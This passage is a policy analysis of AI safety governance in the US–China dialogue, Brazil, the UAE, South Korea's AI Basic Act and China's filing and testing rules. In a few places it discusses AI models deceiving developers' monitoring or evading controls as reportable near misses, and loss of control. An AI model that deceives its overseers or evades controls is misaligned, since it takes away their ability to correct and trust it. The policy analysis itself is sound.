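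Later that month the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also includes a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November, saying that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the Indian newspaper Mint gives much the same account in *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Before travelling to China for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, Bessent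 said that the two sides would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen.

Bessent described an expected exchange of methods, which is still far from a working arrangement. Nothing he said would give either country access to the other's unreleased models. The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, a prompt explanation might stop officials from mistaking an accident for an attack.

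It is unclear which Chinese body would supply the testing expertise. CAISI is the obvious candidate on the American side because it already tests Chinese models. CnAISDA's founders designed it for such conversations, and its members include China's best-known evaluators. But trade officials held the September talks, and Bessent is a finance minister, so the dialogue could easily bypass CnAISDA, a network with no staff and no formal place in government.

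### China's new international organisation

China has also created an international body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced his government's support for such an organisation in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

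Brazil is a founding member. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), from an Arabic-language news site, counts 12 Asian and ten African countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Press reports don't mention South Korea or the UAE as members, but they name only some of the 29, so either may have joined.

WAICO mainly aims to spread AI. *What to expect from China's global AI conference*, from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu, lists its three goals as cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and joint governance. At the opening of the conference in Shanghai, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

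The founding agreement commits members to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but the published aims don't include testing models or obtaining them before release, so WAICO is no substitute for an AI safety institute. It would most plausibly affect safety through technical standards. *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*, from the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, reports that the organisation wants to help developing countries shape these standards. If members agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, a country without its own institute could use that method, but it might settle for the method even if it were weak.

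Accounts of WAICO's relationship to the United Nations also differ, but they are compatible, since an organisation can be independent of the UN and still have its approval. China Economic Review describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. China stresses that members will uphold the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a natural development of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023.

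### Brazil's proposed institute

Brazil had no AI safety institute when CEBRI and ITS Rio published their proposal in 2025. Other public bodies do related work. Inmetro, the national institute for measurement and standards, studies the safety and reliability of AI and has opened a centre for this work. The data protection agency deals with AI that uses personal data and would gain a larger role under the bill in Congress. The government also plans a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI.

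CEBRI and ITS Rio want Brazil to have an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute". It would do research, publish technical guidelines, and connect Brazilian organisations with one another and with institutes abroad. It would advise the government and companies but have no power to make or enforce rules.

Four main reasons lie behind this design.

- **Breadth.** CEBRI and ITS Rio think that the early institutes concentrated too heavily on safety, and sometimes on threats to human survival, at the expense of fairness, competitiveness and useful applications. They saw the Paris summit, where governments talked more about investment, as a sign that priorities had changed.
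- **Scarce expertise.** Few people in Brazil can evaluate advanced AI, and it would be expensive for every ministry, regulator and company to hire its own. A shared institute could serve them all.
- **Duplication.** Inmetro and the data protection agency already have their own responsibilities. The new institute would support them and adapt foreign testing methods instead of inventing new ones.
- **Independence.** A new government can quickly change the direction of a body that it alone controls. CEBRI and ITS Rio would therefore share control among government, companies, universities and civil society, as Brazil already does with the committee that oversees its internet.

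The argument for independence looks stronger after the upheaval at the American institute in 2025. But CEBRI and ITS Rio admit that shared control leads to slower and more conservative decisions, and that a fully independent centre would make it harder for government officials to take part formally. Shared control could also give AI companies a say in running the body that evaluates their products.

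The report discloses that Microsoft paid for part of it. A large supplier of AI would probably prefer an institute that promotes AI and can't regulate it. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and most other institutes have no regulatory powers either. The proposed institute is unusual because it would have to promote AI as well as look for its dangers. It may therefore find it awkward to publish a result that discourages people from using a popular product.

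Some of the experts consulted on the proposal seem to have had similar doubts. More than 25 Brazilian participants, about two-thirds of them from government organisations, discussed a draft in March 2025. One of their main points was that the institute should limit itself to safety and risk, especially "red lines", meaning uses of AI that should be off limits. Participants also suggested public, private or mixed funding, perhaps through an existing body such as Inmetro. The proposal gives no figure for staff or budget.

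Even a well-funded Brazilian institute would struggle to test frontier models before release, because their developers are abroad and would gain little from giving early access to a body that can't affect their sales. The institute could still do useful work on models already on the market. For example, a model's safeguards may be less reliable in Portuguese than in English, and foreign testers are unlikely to prioritize checking this.

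The *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), from Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, proposes R$23.03 billion of investment by 2028 from loans, public funds and private companies. The published budget assigns R$103.25 million of this, or about 0.4%, to regulation and governance. The plan also covers computing infrastructure, training, public services and business innovation.

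Brazil's R$103.25 million is a little under $20 million at 2025 exchange rates and has to last several years. South Korea planned to spend $7.2–14.4 million a year on its institute alone. The Brazilian money also has to cover much more than safety, since this part of the plan aims to protect copyright, workers and the integrity of information. Its small share of the plan's budget doesn't necessarily mean neglect, because supercomputers cost far more than lawyers and researchers. But the money would cover little if Brazil also wanted to test frontier models.

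### The UAE

The UAE has none of the eight institutes that CEBRI and ITS Rio surveyed, and it was not a founding member of the international network. Its officials can get expert advice on the state of the science through the country's nominee to the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, but they can't determine from a general report whether a particular model is safe to release.

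The UAE may not need a special law to get early access to models made at home. The government backs TII, which makes the Falcon models, so it could presumably ask to examine a new model before publication. Independence would be difficult, because the state would be checking a developer that it funds and wants to succeed. For imported models, Emirati officials would depend on the developer's own tests, the findings of foreign institutes, or whatever access they could negotiate as a condition of doing business.

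## South Korea's legal safety duties for the largest models

Of the four countries, only South Korea has a law in force that specifically requires developers of the largest AI models to manage severe risks. The duties are in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act. The government added them because very advanced AI might one day escape human control, according to *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, a report in the newspaper 경향신문 from the day the Act took effect.

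These duties are at most the first set by a national law, though officials called them a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The European Union's safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and California's law on frontier AI took effect three weeks before the Korean one.

Article 32 covers only high-performance AI, a class defined partly by the 10^26 FLOP threshold. In January 2026 the ministry said no model in the world was in this class.

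### What developers must do

The developer of a covered model has three duties:

- identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, including during development and training;
- run a risk management system that monitors safety incidents and responds to them;
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

If testing showed that a model gave useful advice on attacking a power grid, its developer would have to estimate how likely misuse was and how much damage it could cause. The developer would then have to reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests or by limiting who can use it, and monitor for misuse after release.

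However, the developer doesn't need the ministry's approval to release the model. Article 32 also sets no level of risk at which the developer must hold a model back. In this respect it requires less than the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised to set such a level for themselves. The advantage of the Korean law is that a developer can't withdraw from it.

The Act has separate rules for high-impact and generative AI, which apply whatever the model's size (Shin & Kim, *AI Basic Act Update*, 2026). Before offering any AI product, a company must check whether the product's use, in hiring for example, makes it high-impact. If so, the company needs plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. It must also put a named person in charge of oversight, publish the main points of its plans and keep records for five years. Providers of high-impact or generative AI must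 tell users in advance that a product uses AI, and generative AI providers must label what it produces. People must be able to recognise the label on a deepfake, but an invisible watermark is enough for most other output.

Providers of high-impact AI, such as hiring tools, must publish how they manage risk. For the largest models, Shin & Kim mentions only a duty to submit results to the minister, so their developers may not have to inform the public.

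### When reports are due

The Act leaves the practical details of Article 32 to a ministry notice. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four levels of rules, each more detailed than the one before: the Act, the Enforcement Decree, ministry notices and non-binding guidelines.

The ministry published a first draft of the notice in September 2025. Under that draft, a developer would have submitted its results:

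- within three months of confirmation that the duties applied to its model;
- within one month of a material change or a new risk;
- within seven days of a serious incident;
- once a year after that.

If confirmation came on the day of release, a model could be on the market for almost three months before the ministry received anything. By then, people could have copied an open-weight model thousands of times.

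A draft guideline accompanied the notice, with forms, examples and advice on testing models, monitoring them and handling incidents. The ministry has since issued guidelines on advanced AI safety, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary for exporters. The notice, however, was still a draft in August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. Only the Act, the decree and non-binding guidelines dealt with Article 32 at that point, according to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The detailed reporting timetable therefore seems to have had no legal force at the time.

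The 2026 draft contains a stricter procedure for incidents. A company must tell the ministry within 24 hours of becoming aware of one. It must describe its initial response within seven days of that first report, and explain how it dealt with the incident within 15 days, apparently also counted from the first report. The final report must give the cause, the scale of the harm, the steps taken to remove any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a repeat.

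BSA compares these deadlines with two foreign laws:

| Rules | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2026 draft | 24 hours for the first report | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a possible death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

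BSA's request for more time to file the first report isn't very convincing, because that report seems to require little more than notice that something has happened, and early notice could help officials warn other users. Its objection to the 15-day deadline for the final report is stronger. Finding out why a large model behaved as it did can easily take longer, and a company forced to name a cause by then may have to guess. BSA suggests requiring the final report "as soon as practicable" instead. Requiring an interim report after 15 days would stop companies from delaying indefinitely.

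The draft is also unclear about when the 24 hours begin. A company may suspect an incident, then think it likely, and only later confirm it. BSA wants the 24 hours to start at confirmation, which would prevent false alarms but let a company postpone its report by investigating slowly. The draft doesn't settle who has to report, either. A developer may not know about an accident at a hospital that uses its model unless the hospital tells it.

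### What counts as an incident

Under the draft, an incident occurs when a risk to someone's life, body or fundamental rights becomes real, or when public safety suffers serious harm, "due to a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". BSA supports a high threshold for reporting but thinks this wording is too loose, since even an inaccurate answer might qualify. Companies could flood the ministry with trivial reports. They might also look for fewer risks, because a harm they had never listed would be easier to leave unreported. BSA would limit reports to specified harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage.

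The draft may be too narrow for frontier risks, though. A model that helps a criminal plan an attack isn't malfunctioning, because it is doing what the user asked. The ministry could call this "a similar cause", but a company could argue otherwise. The draft's definition also seems to require actual harm, which would exclude near misses that officials would want to know about, such as a case where a model deceived its developer's monitoring system but staff caught it before anyone was hurt.

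California's definition of a critical safety incident covers some near misses, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls outside of testing, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. BSA cites this definition as an example of precise drafting, but BSA's own list of harms would exclude such cases. The ministry could satisfy both concerns with a short list of serious harms and another of serious warning signs.

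### Foreign developers

South Korea's law applies to foreign companies that serve its market, but officials need someone in the country to deal with. A foreign AI company with no address or office in South Korea must therefore name a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won ($662 million);
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million);
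- it averaged at least a million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order.

The representative submits the Article 32 results on the company's behalf and deals with the ministry on high-impact AI. Google and OpenAI probably don't need a representative because they have offices in Seoul. The rule matters more for developers that serve Korean users entirely from abroad.

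In December 2025 comments on the draft decree, BSA asked the ministry to count only revenue from Korean users and to make the representative a contact point with no legal liability for the company's conduct. The 1 trillion won condition counts worldwide revenue, so a large company may need a representative even if it has very few customers in South Korea. Counting worldwide revenue makes sense for frontier risk, because one customer could do great damage with a dangerous model and appointing a representative costs a large company little.

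The conditions may still miss some important developers. If a foreign start-up launched a chatbot in January and had two million daily users in South Korea by February, it wouldn't meet the user condition until the end of the year. A developer that gives away an open-weight model might never meet any of the conditions, because other companies would run the model and collect the revenue.

### Investigations and fines

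The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Shin & Kim's summary and a newspaper guide to the law, 민, 곽 and 조 (2026), in *‘AI 워터마크’ 사업자에만 의무… 과태료 처분 1년 이상 유예*, together show that it applies to three kinds of breach:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI;
- failing to name a domestic representative;
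- disobeying an order from the ministry.

This list does not include failing to assess a model's risks. If a developer ignored Article 32, the ministry would first have to find out and order it to comply, and could fine the developer only if it disobeyed that order.

South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won would hardly matter to a large company. For a foreign company with 1 trillion won in annual revenue, it is 0.003% of that revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

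A serious assessment of a frontier model takes specialists weeks and would cost far more than $20,000, so a developer that cared only about money would pay the fine. An order from the ministry may still sway developers, particularly Korean ones, who would not want to anger a ministry that also funds domestic AI models. Foreign developers have less to lose, though many would want to avoid the bad publicity.

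In its December comments, BSA also asked that the ministry investigate only when it has reasonable grounds to believe a company has broken the law, and said a complaint alone should not be enough. It also wanted officials to get a court's permission for on-site inspections. Court permission is a sensible safeguard against abuse. Requiring evidence of a breach is harder to justify for frontier risk, because people outside the company may not be able to detect a missing or careless risk assessment until something goes wrong.

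The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year for these powers, so ordinary enforcement can't begin before 22 January 2027. Until then, it will investigate or impose fines only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The duties themselves already apply, as a lawyer at the firm Yoon & Yang points out (이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*).

A grace period is poorly suited to Article 32, which is supposed to prevent disasters. During the grace period, the ministry would probably investigate a neglected risk assessment only after people had died or suffered some other serious harm. A grace period is reasonable for labelling rules, since a missing label rarely does lasting damage.

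### The first seven months

The ministry's help desk for companies received only about ten enquiries on the Act's first day, according to 민 and colleagues. Under the ministry's interpretation of the conditions, no developer had to send it an Article 32 report at that point. In August, BSA was still warning that companies would have to prepare risk assessments and incident procedures if the notice became final, which suggests that regular reporting had not begun.

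Officials described the law as unfinished. Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's AI policy chief, compared it to a vehicle setting off with its doors still open, ZDNet Korea reported. He said the government would proceed slowly while fixing what was missing and building public agreement. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, promised to improve any unreasonable parts.

The National Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. Some changes applied from January and the rest, along with an amended decree, from 21 July 2026. The changes mainly promote AI, for example by encouraging public bodies to adopt it, according to another Yoon & Yang lawyer, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. The draft of the amended decree also added job seekers and farmers, among others, to the groups whose views officials must consider in AI policy, according to Shin & Kim.

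Members of the Assembly then proposed more changes, in nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). By 7 August, seven had gone to the committee responsible for science and technology, and the other two were at the public notice stage.

On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and other members introduced the most important of these bills for frontier risk. It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for high-risk models. They overlook Article 32, but their description is fair in practice as long as no model meets its conditions.

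Designation would let officials act on a dangerous model even if it falls below the compute threshold. They would need good evidence about what a model can do, so the AI Safety Institute's tests would matter more. To pass, the bill would need votes from the Democratic Party, which holds a majority in the Assembly.

Kim Hyun, a Democratic Party member, proposed rules for AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by operating other software. Companies would have to decide in advance what an agent may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another Democratic bill would make public bodies check the security of AI systems before using them. These practical measures against cyberattacks and accidents don't depend on the size of the model. Most of the other bills concern matters such as labelling, training data, workers and children.

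### Too much law or too little

Companies and campaigners criticise the Act for opposite reasons. ITIF, which wants to abolish the compute threshold, says the Act burdens companies with "process-heavy reporting" when their systems should be judged on how well they perform. BSA went further in December 2025 and urged the ministry to suspend all the duties in Articles 31 to 36. People in the Korean industry told ZDNet Korea that companies had to study the decree, notices and guidelines together to work out what the law required. One warned that developers might lose the will to build advanced models if the government didn't make clear how it would judge the models' risks.

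The ministry replies that it regulates as little as possible. An official told ZDNet Korea that, apart from labelling, very few cases were subject to regulation straight away, and companies can get free advice from the help desk. The ministry also describes the compute threshold as a way to prepare for future risks, not an absolute test of which models are dangerous. This reply answers the complaint about cost well, because Article 32 costs companies almost nothing while no model qualifies, but it does little to address the complaint about uncertainty. A company planning a very large training run needs to know whether the duties will apply when it finishes, and it can't work that out from the ministry's claim that nobody qualifies today.

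Civil society groups think the law is too weak. Kim Ha-na, who chairs the digital information committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, told the Kyunghyang Shinmun that it gives no rights to people affected by AI. She also wants it to ban some uses, as the EU does. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports criticism that the rules on high-impact AI are too narrow. It gives the example of Hyundai Steel's use of robotic patrol dogs at a plant in Dangjin, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers and which the rules would probably not cover.

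A ministry official added to critics' worries by saying that a hiring system isn't high-impact if the personnel department makes the final decision. A company might then avoid the duties by having someone approve whatever the system recommends. The lawyer who wrote about the grace period doubts this would work because, under the ministry's own guideline, it matters whether human involvement is genuine.

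Some critics also doubt that South Korea can control foreign systems such as xAI's chatbot Grok, which caused an outcry over sexualised deepfakes of children. The government says that other laws, including those on sexual violence and online content, already deal with individuals who make or spread illegal material. Leaving individuals to these laws is reasonable for deepfakes, since the police can look for the person responsible. It works much less well for frontier risk, because punishment can't undo a biological attack and there might be nobody to punish if a model escaped human control.

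The two sides' complaints are compatible. A conscientious developer of a covered model would have to write assessments, monitor incidents and meet short deadlines, while a careless one would risk an order and a fine of about $20,000. More paperwork would make that imbalance worse. A much larger fine for disobeying an order would reduce it. Requiring developers to submit the first assessment before release would let officials object early enough to matter.

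## China's filing and testing rules for public AI services

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services in China had completed the official procedure that providers go through before release. By comparison, South Korea's duties for the largest models still apply to few developers, if any. The Chinese tests mostly check for illegal, offensive or politically unacceptable content, and barely cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

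### From application to public register

The Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require this procedure, called filing, for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise society, which includes nearly any general chatbot. The steps are:

1. The provider assesses the safety of its training data, its model's answers and the way it runs the service.
2. It applies through its local cyberspace office, where officials review the assessment and can try out the service themselves.
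3. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, reviews the application and completes the filing.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public register.
5. Once the service is running, the provider displays the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page.

Filing sounds like a notification but works much like a licence, since a provider that has to file can't lawfully launch without it.

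An app that merely calls a model already on the register needs only local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). This spares small companies from repeating tests on somebody else's model. It also means officials may look less closely at what the app adds, such as the ability to read email and run code, which can let a model do damage it couldn't do as a plain chatbot.

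Some providers must also file their algorithms. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a Chinese law firm's overview, traces this duty to rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022 and on synthetic media from 2023. Both use the same criterion of influence over public opinion. The CAC therefore regulated news feeds and deepfakes before generative AI, which helps to explain what its tests check.

The register has grown quickly. The table combines the CAC's latest notice with earlier official counts from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The figures for 2024 come from subtracting the 2025 additions.

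| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures are not counts of Chinese AI models or companies. Foreign companies also file. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's.

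In September and October the CAC completed 133 filings, a little over two a day. Local offices share the work, but it seems unlikely that officials could spend weeks examining each model, as a serious test for dangerous abilities would require.

### The tests and their pass marks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the tests since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in full into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard's drafters include a police research institute and several companies whose services it covers, among them Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

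The T in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. But according to its introduction, it is partly meant to support filing, so a provider that ignores it risks having its application rejected. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

The checks begin before training, when a provider must sample each proposed data source, such as a website, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, the provider must sample it again with the same limit, then filter everything that remains. The standard also requires consent for the use of personal information and a reasonable mix of Chinese and foreign sources.

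The provider also writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. Separate banks hold at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. A list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, helps catch forbidden material.

An assessor then draws samples:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
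| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses all sensitive questions. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model has to discuss them, but only in acceptable terms.

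The rules also sensibly apply the pass rate for answers to the model's raw output, before any outside filter is applied. A weakness is that providers can write their own test questions, and a company in a hurry has little reason to make them difficult. Officials can reduce this problem by using their own questions.

### Which harms the tests cover

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The last column of the table shows the number of types multiplied by the minimum number of questions for each type.

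| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
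| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless medical or financial information | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. Politics and discrimination account for three-quarters of the required questions. The bank of questions to refuse and the keyword list only have to cover these two subjects.

None of the 31 types mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest are promoting terrorism, endangering national security, endangering someone's physical or mental health, and "other content prohibited by laws". A provider could put questions about nerve agents or malware under these headings, but it could also meet the standard without doing so.

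The pass mark is also far too low for such questions. An average of 90% is tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers because each one does limited harm, but a single working recipe for a weapon could kill thousands of people. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 20 on danger to health, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that gave a harmful answer to all ten could still score 99%. If a model gave dangerous help in only one of every hundred such answers, a test with ten such questions would miss the problem about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).

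The tests measure what a model normally answers, but frontier risk depends on what it can do, so a larger sample wouldn't solve this. A model that knows how to make a pathogen more infectious passes if it refuses to explain how. If the developer releases the weights, someone can train the model to stop refusing without removing the knowledge. To find out what the model knows, testers have to try hard to get past its refusals or test a version without them. The tests are even less suited to detecting loss of control, because a model could answer every question politely and still deceive its developer while working on a long task.

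The checks on training data have the same gap. A scientific paper on virology doesn't count as illegal or unhealthy content, so the filter would normally leave it in. China already requires developers to filter their data, which could help keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the rules target other material.

Some of the security requirements are relevant to frontier risk. Providers must check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), watch for attacks through the model's inputs, and repeat their own assessment after important updates. They must also keep the computers used for training separate from those that serve the public, which makes it harder for an intruder to move between them.

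In November 2025, CAICT, the government think tank that tests models and belongs to CnAISDA, published a report on AI safety. According to a summary in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT found that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, judging that it would be very severe but was unlikely to happen soon.

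CAICT also tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Non-experts got working attack code from them in 32.7% of attempts. All three companies offer chatbots in China, so they have to file. The filing tests may have made their chatbots politically careful, but hadn't made their coding models safe against misuse by hackers.

### Newer binding rules

The amended Cybersecurity Law has contained provisions on AI since 1 January 2026 (Global Times, *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026). They are mainly a statement of policy, in which the state undertakes to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. They set no new tests or thresholds for developers. But they put AI safety supervision into national law, so the CAC can cite a stronger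 authority than its own interim measures when it writes further rules.

Rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies issued them, including the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin written partly with AI, lists the main duties. Providers may not:

- deliberately blur the line between a person and a machine;
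- design a service to replace real relationships, control users psychologically or make them dependent;
- exploit a user's age or illness to push unreasonable purchases;
- collect more personal information than the service needs.

Children and older people get extra protection. The first service of this kind completed its filing in September or October.

These rules address emotional harm, which is a real problem but not a frontier risk. They also touch on manipulation, an ability that would make a model outside human control more dangerous. Merits & Tree adds that a provider can't reduce its liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour". That principle would be useful beyond companion chatbots, because a developer whose AI agent broke into someone's computers would be tempted to use the same excuse.

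China has so far relied on voluntary standards for AI agents. In July 2026 officials released GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven guidance documents on how agents identify themselves, find one another, cooperate and use tools, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry weekly from a Chinese research centre. Identity codes could help investigators trace an agent that caused an accident, but someone building an agent to attack others would leave the code out.

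China also seems to have no binding safety rule specifically for open-weight models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the world's largest open model. The filing rules apply to Moonshot's chatbot, but it is unclear whether they apply to the weights it publishes.

The standard covers models that run on a user's phone rather than on the provider's servers. Such a service must start through an official channel, carry its own keyword filter, keep safety logs and receive updates. These safeguards can work when the provider controls the app, but anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can leave them all out.

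Another proposal, the National Data Administration's draft on data for AI, was still out for consultation at the end of November. It would require companies to take "reasonable and necessary" measures against prohibited output and set up emergency procedures, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). A company that had taken such measures could face less liability, or none. For frontier risk, the effect would depend largely on what counted as reasonable. If passing the filing tests were enough, a company could avoid liability for helping someone build a weapon even if it had never tested for that risk.

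### Penalties and enforcement

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers breaches to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If none of these laws provides a penalty, officials can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the breach is serious, they can suspend the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches.

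Suspension is probably the more effective threat, because losing access to China's users would hurt almost any company. ABC Color reports that more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026.

The authorities do use their powers. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI, and failure to file or register was one of its targets. By early July, according to Merits & Tree, officials had:

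- acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products;
- removed over six million pieces of illegal content;
- penalised more than 26,000 accounts;
- taken down about 1,300 AI products on sale and nine open-source datasets.

The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined. Not all of them had failed to file, since the campaign also covered missing labels, weak filters and poisoned training data. Even so, the number suggests that many small providers had been ignoring the rules.

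App stores help with enforcement. Huawei now checks for a filing before it lists a generative AI app, so a small developer that has not filed can lose its customers without any official contacting it. In the campaign's one result relevant to frontier risk, MiniMax began blocking people who tried to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. The second phase returned to more familiar concerns, such as false information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children.

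### Still no general AI law

China's rules on AI are spread over several sets of measures, and as of 4 November 2026 the country had no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, first announced plans for such a law in 2023, but later plans were vaguer.

Officials repeatedly promised faster work on AI legislation in 2026. In March, the national legislature's standing committee planned only "further research" on such legislation, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). In May, the State Council undertook to accelerate comprehensive legislation, but National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 drafts the council planned to submit that year. The National Development and Reform Commission promised faster work in July and November. The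 agenda for the standing committee's 2–6 November meeting, reported in Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026), included no AI bill.

A law is unlikely to take effect soon. Officials hadn't yet published a bill, and the committee normally reads bills more than once before passing them. Officials also describe the law's purpose as the "healthy development" of AI, so it might do more for the industry than for safety.

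Some Chinese lawyers want the law to address severe risks directly. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a model AI law, argues that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of an AI technology that threatens human survival. AI Safety in China reports that he would attach strict conditions to prevent abuse. This power would fill the largest gap in the filing system, which exempts models that never reach the public. Zhou accepts that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

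### Groundwork for frontier safety, or a distraction from it

China's content rules have arguably created a system that later safety rules could use. Officials can hold back a product before release, which Korean officials can't do under Article 32. They also know who provides each major service and can shut a service down. Developers already filter data, write test questions, monitor users and retest after updates. If the authorities decided that every chatbot must refuse to help with nerve agents, they could add that risk to the standard, and more than a thousand providers would know how to comply.

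Experts close to the regulator have also shown some interest in frontier risk. The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, where in November 2025 an expert committee proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments and the deployment of dangerous models. The government's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework discusses severe risks too. But official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the experts may have had little influence on the leadership.

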